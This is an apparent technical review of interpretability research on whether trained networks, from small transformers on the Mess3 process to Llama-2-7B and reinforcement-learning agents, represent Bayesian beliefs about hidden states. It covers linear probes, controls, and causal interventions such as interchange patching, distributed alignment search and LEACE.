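The main example is a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols, both numbered 1 to 3. At each step the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol with its new state's number with probability 0.85, and each other symbol with probability 0.075. An observer who starts out thinking all three states equally likely and sees a 1 should believe (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second 1 raises the probability of state 1 to 0.97. If the second symbol is a 2 instead, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Seeing the 2 first and then the 1 gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), because the state may have changed between the two symbols, which makes the later one better evidence of the current state.

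Predictions about the future are linear in the belief. For any future event $F$,

$$P(F \mid \text{history}) = \sum_s b(s)\,v_F(s),$$

where $v_F(s)$ is the probability of $F$ when the source is in state $s$. This is the law of total probability, and it works because the earlier history has no further influence once the state is known. In Mess3 the next symbol is a 1 with probability 0.77 from state 1 and 0.11 from either of the others, so its overall probability is about $0.11 + 0.66\,b_1$.

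In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) prove the same result for games with hidden information. They infer that if a transformer holds its belief in the residual stream, a linear probe should recover it. This inference needs an extra assumption about how the network stores the belief, because linear predictions make a linear code convenient but not necessary. In their own example, an observer working out which of two coins is in use stores a log-likelihood ratio, to which each toss adds a fixed amount. The ratio is graded and easy to update, but the probability of either coin is a nonlinear function of it.

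### A fractal in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3. The model learned to predict the next symbol in sequences of up to ten symbols and never received the hidden states. They ran it on every possible sequence, computed the correct posterior at every position, and used least squares to fit an affine map from the final layer's activations to the posteriors. The map picked out a plane in the 64-dimensional space, and within that plane the activations formed the predicted fractal.

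The fractal follows from the update rule. Each symbol shrinks the whole triangle of beliefs into a smaller region near one corner, and the next symbol shrinks the result again, so the possible posteriors form a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. A reader's comment on the forum LessWrong, *Is it accurate to summarize the headline result as follows?*, concludes that the shape is less surprising than it looks, because any system that tracks the hidden state in a roughly Bayesian way will produce it. The finding is then that the network represents the probability of each state linearly. An experimenter still wants to establish this, and a network is less likely to match an intricate shape by accident. If the hidden state never changes, as with a fixed goal in the kitchen, the posteriors depend only on the numbers of lefts and rights and form a grid of points rather than a fractal.

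Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the sequences and applied it to the other 80 per cent, the fractal still appeared, with about the same error. They also shuffled the posteriors among the sequences, which kept the target shape but broke its link to the activations. A map fitted to the shuffled data sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the regression wasn't imposing the shape on unrelated data. When they repeated the analysis at several points during training, the fractal emerged gradually, and its error fell as the transformer's predictions improved.

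The last control is the most informative, because it shows that training improved the match. The benchmark in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* includes a similar check, comparing trained activations with those of an untrained transformer. It also requires evidence beyond geometry. If an experimenter sorts activations into discrete states, the transitions between those states in fresh data must match those of the hidden process, and changing the state inside the network must have the effect specific to that state. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the transformer carries out Bayesian updating. Emneby and colleagues later found that edits along the directions of an ordinary least-squares probe barely changed its output.

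Another weakness of Mess3 as a test is that a network that represented only its next-symbol prediction could show the same fractal. Each symbol's probability is a constant plus a multiple of one state's probability, so the set of correct predictions is a shrunken copy of the set of beliefs.

### Beliefs that the next output does not reveal

Shai and colleagues separated the two possibilities with a process called Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR). It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows where the cycle begins and has just seen the first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the first bit helps determine the third. The observer's belief after seeing a 0 therefore differs from the belief after seeing a 1, although both give the same prediction for the next bit. The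 process has five hidden states and 36 distinct belief states, many of which share a next-bit prediction.

Shai and colleagues found the belief geometry when they joined the activations from all of the transformer's layers into one long vector. No single layer showed it, including the final one. They then measured the distances between pairs of beliefs in the transformer's representation, and compared them with the distances between the true posteriors and between the correct next-bit predictions. The posterior distances accounted for the measured distances well ($R^2 = 0.95$), but the prediction distances did not ($R^2 = 0.31$). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions between beliefs that weren't needed to predict the next bit.

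The network had a reason to keep these distinctions, because a network that discards the first bit can't predict the third. But by the last layer it only has to predict the next bit, so distinctions that don't affect that prediction can disappear, and an experimenter who probes only that layer may miss a belief. Joining the layers gives the probe many more numbers to fit, which makes held-out and shuffled controls more important. Perfect prediction also doesn't require linear storage, since Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

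The distance comparison separates beliefs about goals from the policy's plan. In the kitchen, a helper should ask for clarification both when the probability of A is 0.6 and when it is 0.8, so the same action can accompany different beliefs. The experimenter can collect many pairs of histories, measure the distance between the activations in each pair, and check whether these distances track differences in the posteriors or in the policy's action probabilities. If they track the action probabilities, the supposed belief may be only a plan.

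### Several hidden facts at once

A policy usually has to infer more than its partner's goal. It may also be uncertain about the partner's skill, or about what is behind a closed door. The dimension of a joint belief grows quickly with the number of these hidden factors, because the belief must cover every combination of their values. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) tested whether networks keep one joint belief or a separate belief for each factor.

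They ran five small processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols. Nothing in a symbol showed that it had parts. A joint belief over the five processes would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while separate beliefs would need two each, or ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the transformer's activations. To see how the processes shared this space, the researchers varied one at a time while holding the outputs of the others fixed. The subspaces for the different processes overlapped heavily before training and were nearly at right angles afterwards.

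Keeping a separate belief about each factor loses no information when the factors are independent given the symbols seen. The researchers replaced some symbols with random ones, which made the correct beliefs about different factors depend on one another, so separate beliefs would lose information. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded later if the noise was strong enough for the simplification to make predictions noticeably worse. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent type, gave similar but less clear results, which are relevant here because many policies with memory are recurrent.

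Separate subspaces would let an experimenter find and edit a belief about the goal without disturbing the rest, but beliefs about a partner's goal and reliability are usually linked. Suppose the partner in the kitchen is equally likely to have a $\beta$ of 1 or 3, and moves left once and right once. If the goal is A, there is a 98 per cent chance that $\beta$ is 1, since a reliable partner who wanted A would hardly ever go right. If the goal is B, both values remain equally likely. A network with separate estimates of goal and reliability can't represent this link, so its beliefs about the goal may be systematically wrong after further moves, even though it represents graded uncertainty.

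### Poker and planted variables

The processes above are tiny, and their designers know every probability. Kamel and colleagues studied a more realistic game, six-player Texas Hold'em poker. They trained a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on more than two million simulated hands, then probed it for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80 per cent of the time and a small neural network about 98 per cent. The cards determine the rank, so this result concerns the state of the game and involves no uncertainty.

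Their probe for equity, a hand's chance of winning, is closer to a belief. With the other players' cards hidden, its predictions correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulation. But equity is a single number that summarises many possible opposing hands, so a network could estimate it from the strength of its own cards without a posterior over anyone else's. When Kamel and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, they saw triangles that resembled a belief simplex, with different hand ranks in different areas. They leave to future work whether the triangles represent beliefs. Three clusters of best guesses also form a triangle, so the shape is weak evidence of beliefs until someone compares the points inside it with computed posteriors.

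*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) combines ordinary-looking text with an exact posterior. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, generated the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions at each word or word fragment (token). The direction was the hidden state. At each step it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea could compute the probability that Gemma would produce each token under every direction, so the update rule gave the exact posterior. A smaller transformer then learned to predict the text without access to Gemma or the hidden state.

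A linear probe on the smaller transformer reached an $R^2$ of 0.49 against the exact posterior. The probe's most likely state was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer. The most useful control was a transformer trained on text with the same eight directions, but with jumps to any other state instead of only to neighbours on the ring. It could learn what each state looks like in text as well as the original could, but it could not learn the ring. A probe on this control reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the ring text.

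Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on knowing how the hidden state moves. After enough tokens in one state, the text indicates the state, and the exact posterior is close to certain. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to knowledge of the transitions and checked this on the text before each document's first switch, where such knowledge can't help. The two transformers performed the same there. So there is evidence of tracking the particular process, but it is much smaller than the full score, and Jerpelea ran no causal tests.

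A goal experiment can use the same kind of control. The experimenter trains a second policy with partners who give the same cues about each goal but switch goals in a different pattern, then tests both policies on the same episodes. If their probes do equally well, the first policy may only recognise what a partner with each goal tends to look like.

Jerpelea also averaged the activations for each state and found that the eight averages lay in ring order. Such plots are easy to misread, because right after a switch the activations still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this alone pulls neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the main two dimensions. A more specific search still found it in another plane, where the true order fitted better than all 2,519 alternative orders. Averages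 by goal show only how the network arranges the goals, not how it represents uncertainty between them.

### The recent-window account

The update rule works one symbol at a time, with each belief computed from the last. A transformer instead reads all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer copes with this on Mess3. Its attention step, which gathers information from earlier positions, adds a separate correction for each symbol:

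$$r = \pi + \sum_{s}\big[P(\text{state now} \mid \text{symbol at } s) - \pi\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the belief before any evidence. The weight on a symbol $n$ steps back shrinks as $(1-3x)^n$, where $x$ is the chance of moving to a particular other state. In the version of Mess3 described above, $x$ is 0.05 and a symbol ten steps back has about a fifth of the weight of the latest one. The activations after attention formed a fractal that differed from the belief geometry. The correct geometry appeared only after the next part of the network had transformed the sum.

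If old symbols matter so little, a network may do nearly as well by ignoring them. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* develops this rival account using a transformer with one layer and one attention head, trained on a three-state hidden Markov model. The attention fell mostly on a few recent symbols, and a probe could read those symbols from the activations. The weights the transformer had learned for producing its output were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor that uses only the last eight symbols, so the transformer was applying fixed weights to a window of recent symbols.

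A predictor that uses only the last eight symbols of Mess3 can pass a geometric test, because the belief computed from those symbols is close to the full posterior. Shai and colleagues used sequences of at most ten symbols, so a window of eight would have covered nearly all the evidence.

The researchers also tested whether Qwen-3-1.7B, a pretrained language model that had to infer each source's rules from the sequence in its prompt, causally uses the beliefs that a probe decodes from its activations. They took pairs of sequences that implied different most likely states and edited the model's activations on one sequence using information from the other. The broadest edit replaced the whole residual vector, a narrower one replaced only its main directions of variation, and the narrowest made the smallest change that would switch the probe's output to the other sequence's belief. They then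 checked whether the model's most likely next symbol changed to the one implied by the other belief, and how closely its full predicted distribution matched the distribution that belief implied.

All three edits worked in much of the network. They failed in the earliest layers whenever the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, even though the probe already read the belief well in those layers. The researchers also edited other quantities the model might be tracking. Statistics that use only the latest symbol were easy to decode in every setting, but editing them had almost no effect when the state changed slowly. Editing a prediction based on the last four symbols had a strong effect in that case. The study concludes that language models learn approximations based on a limited window of recent symbols instead of exact step-by-step inference.

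The comparison favours the window account but isn't conclusive. Edits based on the exact posterior also steered the output, so the causal test is consistent with both accounts. The test used only pairs of sequences with different most likely states, so it can't show how the output would respond if confidence changed but the best guess didn't. Qwen also had to learn each source's rules from the prompt, whereas a policy can learn its partners' habits over a long training run.

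### The order test for a fixed goal

A fixed goal separates the accounts more sharply than a changing hidden state does. If the partner's goal never changes, the matrix $T^{(a)}$ for each action has the partner's likelihoods on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The update then just multiplies the probability of each goal by a likelihood. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, left-right must lead to the same posterior as right-left. Old evidence keeps its full weight, so in the formula of Piotrowski and colleagues, $x$ is zero and the weights never shrink.

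The table applies this to the kitchen example with $\beta = 1$. Each entry gives the values for dishes A, B and C that a network would hold if it stored the quantity on the left.

| What the network stores | Left, left | Left, right | Right, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The posterior | 0.75, 0.24, 0.01 | 0.23, 0.54, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.54, 0.23 |
| The best guess | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A sum of separate corrections | 0.84, 0.33, −0.17 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
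| A posterior that gives the older move half weight | 0.68, 0.29, 0.03 | 0.15, 0.46, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.46, 0.15 |
| A posterior from the latest move only | 0.59, 0.33, 0.08 | 0.08, 0.33, 0.59 | 0.59, 0.33, 0.08 |

If the policy favours recent moves, the two orders lead to different points, and these are further apart if it uses only the last move. A sum of corrections passes the order test, but it returns to its starting value after a left and a right, while the correct posterior has moved towards B. No affine map can separate two points that coincide in the activations, so this error would show up in the geometry. The experimenter needs both tests, because the order test can't distinguish a posterior from such a sum and the position test may miss a mild preference for recent evidence.

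Longer histories reveal when a network relies on a longer window of recent moves. Suppose the partner makes four lefts, followed by two lefts and two rights in any order. The full posterior gives A a probability of 0.63, but a network that uses only the last four moves would give it 0.13. In a process like Mess3, the early moves would have lost much of their relevance by then, so the two probabilities would be closer.

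After the two orders, the activations should match along the directions that carry the belief, but they can differ elsewhere. A network may encode which move came last for some other purpose, and Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks often keep such details. The experimenter must find the belief directions using other histories, because fitting a map to the test pair would tend to bring its two members together. The remaining gap is easiest to judge against a meaningful distance, such as the one between left-left and right-right.

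The two histories must also contain the same evidence. In a real kitchen, a step to the right means something different when the partner is already standing by the ingredients on the left, so each action should occur in the same situation in both orders. The partner must not react to the helper or alternate on purpose.

If the partner can change goals, the correct posterior does depend on the order of the partner's actions. With a one in ten chance of a switch before each new action, the probability of A is 0.20 after left-right and 0.31 after right-left. An experimenter can test for this by training one policy with partners who keep their goals and another with partners who switch. If each policy has learned the correct posterior for its partners, the two orders should lead to the same posterior in the first policy and to posteriors that differ by the predicted amount in the second. A general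 habit of favouring recent evidence would produce a difference in both policies.

### From prediction to reward

Shai and colleagues trained their transformers with a loss that penalised every error in every predicted probability. The expected payoff of each action is linear in the belief, just as predictions are, but a policy trained on reward only has to choose the action with the highest payoff, and the same action is best across large areas of the triangle. The policy may represent beliefs near a decision boundary precisely and merge the rest, which would distort the triangle. Reward also arrives less often than a prediction error, so the network gets less information about where its beliefs are wrong.

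Kuo and colleagues showed the effect in a task with a hidden goal. An agent drives a cart along a track towards a target at one end, and has to infer which end from a noisy signal of the target's distance. Both the agent trained only on reward and the agent whose memory learned to predict came close to the best possible return. The predicting agent had a narrow layer between its memory and its choice of action, and the states of that layer matched the Bayesian beliefs most closely in both directions of translation. The reward-only agent had a layer of the same size in the same place, so the layer's narrowness does not explain the difference. Letting reward shape the predicting agent's memory as well did not generally bring it closer to the Bayesian beliefs.

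The difference can matter when conditions change. In the version of the Tiger problem where the tiger moves, Kuo and colleagues trained both agents with hints that were right 70 per cent of the time, then tested them with hints that were right 80 per cent. The predicting agent's average return was −15.9, close to the best possible, while the reward-only agent's was −25.6. An agent whose memory holds something like a posterior may cope better because the same belief calls for the same action however reliable the hints were.

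Reward can still lead a policy to store information about another player. *IRumAI* (2026) describes a policy that learned the card game rummy by reinforcement learning. A linear probe on its activations predicted which cards the opponent held, using 6,000 games against three scripted players. The baseline was card counting, which spreads probability evenly over every card not known to be elsewhere. The 13 cards the probe ranked highest included 47.2 per cent of the opponent's hand on average, 9.9 percentage points more than card counting achieved. The probe's overall score for ranking cards (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.744, only 0.034 higher than card counting's. The policy had probably used information from the opponent's draws and discards. But these scores depend only on how the probe orders the cards, so they can't show whether the policy holds graded probabilities.

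A fair test of a policy trained on reward covers only the distinctions that its task rewarded. For example, if the kitchen helper always decides after four moves, its failure to separate three lefts and a right from two of each is not evidence about its ability to represent uncertainty. The policy's choices also limit which beliefs appear in the recordings. A helper that ends the episode by serving A as soon as the probability of A passes 0.9 will rarely reach the corners of the triangle. Shai and colleagues could run their transformer on every possible sequence, and an experimenter can do something similar by feeding the policy scripted histories that cover the whole triangle. Histories that continue after the policy would have acted are unlike anything in its training, so they need a separate score.

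## Intervening on the candidate belief

A probe reads a network's activations without changing them, so it can find a belief that doesn't affect the policy's choices. Suppose the kitchen helper's memory holds a count of its partner's left moves, but the layers that choose an action don't use it. A probe would recover the posterior from the count, yet the helper would act the same if the count were wrong. To learn whether the policy uses the belief, the experimenter has to change it inside the network and see whether the policy's actions change.

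Activations can strongly affect a model's output even when a probe decodes them poorly, and can have no effect even when a probe decodes them well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions strongly influenced the answer, but a linear probe read the count from them poorly. In the final layer, the probe read the count well from those positions, but swapping the activations between images did not change the answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in the model Qwen3-VL-8B. At one layer, random directions distinguished between two tasks with 82.5 per cent accuracy on average. Editing along one particular direction changed the output far more than 100 random edits of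 the same size, but that direction distinguished between the tasks with only 54.0 per cent accuracy.

### A prediction for the kitchen helper

Before making any edit, the experimenter should write down its expected effect. The kitchen helper should serve a dish only when its probability is above 0.9, and otherwise ask. Suppose the probe reads (0.60, 0.40, 0) for dishes A, B and C. If the experimenter raises A to 0.95 and lowers B to 0.05, the expected payoff of serving A rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Asking pays 0.8, so the helper should switch to serving A. It should keep asking after a random edit of the same size, or after an edit that raises A only to 0.80.

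A trained policy gives each action a probability, so the switch will be gradual. The experimenter can set the belief in A to several values between 0.5 and 1 and plot the probability of serving A. If the policy uses the belief, the curve should stay low and then rise steeply near 0.9. A steady rise over the whole range suggests that the edit affects the action directly. A steep rise at 0.7 would suggest that the policy's scale differs from the probe's, as it would in an overconfident network.

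An edit that only makes the helper more inclined to serve could still pass this test, so it is worth adding tests that such an edit would fail. One moves 0.35 of the probability from B to C. This changes the belief by the same distance as before but leaves A at 0.60, so the helper should keep asking. Another changes the payoff for asking, provided that payoff varied in training and the helper can see it. In a kitchen where the payoff is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.75, so a belief of 0.80 in A should make the helper serve there but ask in the original kitchen.

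A third prediction is that the edit will persist and affect later behavior. Raising the probability of A from 0.60 to 0.80 should not change the helper's action at first. If the partner then moves left twice, the helper should serve A with the edit (0.93) but ask without it (0.82). This delayed effect would be hard to explain unless the network combines the edited quantity with new evidence, as Bayes' rule requires.

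### Ways to edit the activations

The simplest edit adds a probe's weight vector for some option to the activations, which raises the probe's score for that option. The experimenter has to choose how much to add, since a small amount may do nothing and a large one may disrupt the whole network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a more careful version. For activations $h$, a probe vector $p$ and a target score $\alpha$, the new activations are

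$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p^\top h).$$

This is the smallest change that lifts the score to $\alpha$, and it changes nothing if the score is already that high.

To set a whole belief, the experimenter needs to control several outputs at once. If the probe predicts the posterior as $W^\top h + c$, then shifting the prediction by $\delta$ requires a change $\Delta h$ with $W^\top \Delta h = \delta$. Many changes satisfy this equation, and the pseudoinverse picks the smallest:

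$$\Delta h = (W^\top)^{+}\delta.$$

In the example above, $\delta$ is (0.35, −0.35, 0). A softmax probe produces log-odds instead of probabilities, so the same edit has to raise the log-odds of A against B from 0.41 to 2.94. Both versions move the activations in a straight line, which can be wrong if the network stores the belief on a curved surface.

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another run of the same network. The experimenter runs the policy on a base history and a source history, then copies the source's value along a direction $v$ of length one into the base run:

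$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{base}}\right)v.$$

Suppose the partner has made eight moves in each of two histories, with six lefts and two rights in the base and seven lefts and one right in the source. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of A is 0.63 in the base and 0.93 in the source. Copying the belief from the source into the base should make the helper serve A. Because the histories are equally long, the copied value can't cause this change by carrying information about how much time has passed. Both histories are mixed, so the change also can't come from a helper that only remembers whether the moves were all left, all right or mixed. A source with four lefts and a base with one left and one right would not rule out such a helper.

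The experimenter can also copy the source run's entire memory state, which requires no probe. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call this whole-state patching and use it as the reference for every narrower edit. A recurrent policy's action depends only on its memory and its current observation, so if both histories end with the same observation, replacing the whole memory must reproduce the source run's action probabilities exactly. The experimenter can then compare an edit to the belief alone with this known result.

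Erasure removes the candidate belief instead of changing it. For one direction $w$, the edited activations are $h - w\,(w^\top h)/\lVert w\rVert^2$, so the probe's score no longer varies between histories. This method is called amnesic probing. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes four steps: confirming that the network holds the information, removing it, checking that performance falls further than after removing an equal amount of random information, and checking that putting the information back restores performance.

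Removing exactly the right information is difficult. An early procedure repeatedly fits a probe and deletes the direction it finds. *LEACE* (2023) tried this on parts of speech in the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, the procedure had removed hundreds of dimensions, but a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag. The paper's own method, also called LEACE, calculates a single edit that removes everything a linear probe could use. The edit's effect on BERT's word predictions was concentrated in layer 11, although probes predicted parts of speech most accurately from earlier layers.

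Setting the score to zero may also leave the helper with a strange belief. Setting the belief to its average over training episodes makes more sense, because the average of correct posteriors equals the prior. The helper should then act as if it had seen nothing. In the usual kitchen it would ask, but a damaged network might ask too, so the test is clearer if one dish is so common that an uninformed helper would serve it at once.

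### Learning the subspace from the outcomes of interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) dispenses with the probe and looks for the part of the activations whose exchange has the predicted effect. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it. The experimenter first writes a simple causal model of the policy, for example one in which the moves determine the posterior and the posterior determines the action. The next step is to choose a rotation $R$ of the activation space and reserve a few of the rotated coordinates for the posterior. Three dishes need two coordinates, because the probabilities add up to one. An interchange then produces

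$$h' = R^{-1}\left[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right],$$

where $D$ selects the reserved coordinates. The simple model predicts what the policy should do with the source's belief and the base's circumstances. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ until the network's output comes as close as possible to that prediction, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The experimenter then measures how often new pairs give the predicted output, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

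A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows why the rotation is needed. It computes whether two inputs are both true, and it spreads each input over two neurons by rotating the pair through 20 degrees. Swapping one neuron's value between two runs can give the wrong answer, so the network appears not to represent the inputs separately. Undoing the rotation gives each input its own coordinate, and every swap then gives the right answer.

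### An accurate probe that barely steers

Emneby and colleagues compared probes fitted for accuracy with directions chosen for their effect. Their first network was the transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on the three-state process Mess3, where theory gives the correct output for every belief. They recorded its final activations on all sequences of up to eight symbols. They then fitted an ordinary least-squares probe, which minimises only decoding error, and several ridge probes with different penalties to these activations.

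They then used the pseudoinverse to steer the network from three starting beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, toward 496 target beliefs spread over it. They kept the ridge probe with the lowest intervention loss, which is the mean squared difference between the network's next-symbol probabilities after the edit and those the target belief implies. They also trained DAS to find two coordinates that produced the right next-symbol probabilities when exchanged between runs.

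The second network was the language model Llama-2-7B, which completed sentences about the birth years of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. Emneby and colleagues copied the value along one direction from a source person's name to another person's name and measured whether the model's expected birth decade moved to the source person's.

| Network | Method | Decoding error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction(s) | Angle to DAS |
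|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 0.0000000116 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.0671 | 13.7 | 0.0210 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

On Mess3, the least-squares probe had by far the lowest decoding error, but its intervention loss was 110 times that of the ridge probe. Steering with it changed almost nothing, because its directions were nearly at right angles to those found by DAS. On Llama-2-7B, the least-squares probe's intervention loss was the same as with no edit, while ridge and DAS roughly halved the loss.

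The cause lies in how regression assigns weights. Take the principal directions of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another, so that the regression splits into a separate problem for each. Let $z_j$ be the activation along one direction in record $j$, and $f_j$ the target, both measured from their averages. Ridge regression minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

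Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero and dividing through by $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where cov, the covariance of the activation with the target, is the average of $z_j f_j$, and the variance is the average of $z_j^2$.

Least squares sets $\lambda$ to zero, so a direction with very little variance gets a large weight even if its covariance with the target is tiny. In a finite sample, chance alone typically produces a covariance of about $\sigma_v\sigma_f/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the activation and the target. Dividing by the variance $\sigma_v^2$ gives a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_v$ approaches zero. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight shrinks toward zero instead.

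Here is a made-up example of the effect on steering. Suppose the target has a variance of 1. The network uses a direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance with the target of 1.8, and ignores another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.45 and 10. The unused direction gets a much larger weight, even though it raises the share of variance explained only from 0.81 to 0.82. To raise the decoded value by 1, the pseudoinverse therefore moves the activation by only 0.0045 along the used direction, a tiny fraction of its normal range. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$, the weights become 0.44 and 0.01, and the same increase in the decoded value moves the activation by 2.3 along the used direction, about 500 times as far.

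The least-squares probes put their weight on directions with almost no variance. On Mess3, one such direction held 91.5 per cent of the squared weight. On Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS on the 100 most heavily weighted directions, to check whether many individually useless directions might be effective together, and found no combination that was.

Testing on held-out data doesn't always expose the problem. It did on Llama-2-7B, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out prompts while the ridge probe's barely changed (0.27 to 0.28). But on held-out Mess3 sequences, least squares still decoded about ten times as accurately as ridge, and its edits still had no effect. The table's Mess3 results use the complete set of sequences, so sampling noise can't explain the covariance there, and Emneby and colleagues do not establish its origin. The faithful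 methods also produced a visibly distorted triangle of beliefs, so a near-perfect triangle may come partly from directions that the network never reads.

In Llama-2-7B, the chosen ridge probe largely ignored the top principal direction, even though the variance along it was about 6,700 times that along the probe's own direction. Ridge regression therefore doesn't simply favour the directions that vary most. As the penalty grows, the probe approaches the direction of covariance with the target, and beyond some point edits made with it get worse again. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by intervention loss.

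They also note that even the best edits gave only partial control, that the study covers one language model, and that the theory applies to regression on continuous targets, whereas most probes are classifiers. They prove that least squares is prone to choosing unused directions, but not that ridge will find the used ones. For the kitchen helper, an experimenter could fit ridge probes to the reference posterior, choose the penalty by interventions on some episodes, and report the threshold test on others.

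### Plans in Sokoban and a partner's corridor

Edits along ordinary probe directions can work well in a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck. The agent's recurrent memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Linear probes on a square's numbers could predict whether the agent would later step onto that square, and from which direction. Other probes predicted where it would push a box.

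Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. When they edited the agent's own path in the third layer, it solved 98.8 per cent of levels by the long route, compared with 27.8 per cent for random vectors of similar size. For the box's path, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. In the examples they examined, the edit also changed the decoded plan.

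The five random vectors averaged 27.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so some worked far better than others. An experimenter who tried only one could easily misjudge the baseline.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on standard hard levels, editing one square at a time. Their probe for box directions had an F1 score (accuracy counting both misses and false alarms) of 86.4 per cent, and 49.3 per cent of edits changed the agent's action as intended. The probe for the agent's own direction scored 72.3 per cent, but only 7.1 per cent of edits made with it worked. Bush and colleagues had far more success with the same kind of information, probably because the levels and the extent of the edits differed. When the editing stopped, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the unedited squares still held information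 that contradicted the edit.

The experiment closest to testing beliefs about a partner's goal had a less encouraging result. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Calvin Cao (2026) put two agents in a grid with three corridors, each leading to a goal. Each agent knew its own goal but not its partner's, and collisions reduced reward. Both agents used a modified version of the Sokoban agent's architecture. At the start of an episode, a probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor at chance (F1 0.344). By the fifth step, its F1 score was 0.903.

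Cao then scaled the probe's vector for a corridor to the size of the memory state and added it during a live episode. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next action but did not change its longer course. Of the vectors for the three corridors, only the one for the right-hand corridor produced a larger shift than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35.

Cao thinks the explanation is geometric. Logistic regression finds the direction that best predicts the corridor, but the policy may use a different one. The memory passes through nonlinear gates and then a layer that compresses 2,016 numbers to 256, and the policy may have spread its representation of the partner's goal over many dimensions. A partner's corridor is also less directly tied to any single action than the moves that Bush and colleagues edited. This explanation fits the findings of Emneby and colleagues, but it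 remains untested because Cao did not compare penalties or run DAS.

Another possible reason is that in many situations a changed belief may not require a different action, because an agent that knows its own corridor needs to know its partner's only to avoid a collision. The experiment had no equivalent of the 0.9 threshold to show when the policy should respond.

Cao also warns that, because the two agents shared one set of weights, the decoded information might come from those weights rather than from watching the partner. Cao concludes that future agents should have separate networks.

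A later attempt shows that an edit is hard to interpret without a specific prediction. Cao added a "dish" vector to the 64-number memory of an Overcooked agent, and the team's score fell by 20 points. The edit might have given the agent a false belief about a dish, or it might only have damaged the agent's memory.

### Forcing a network into a known state

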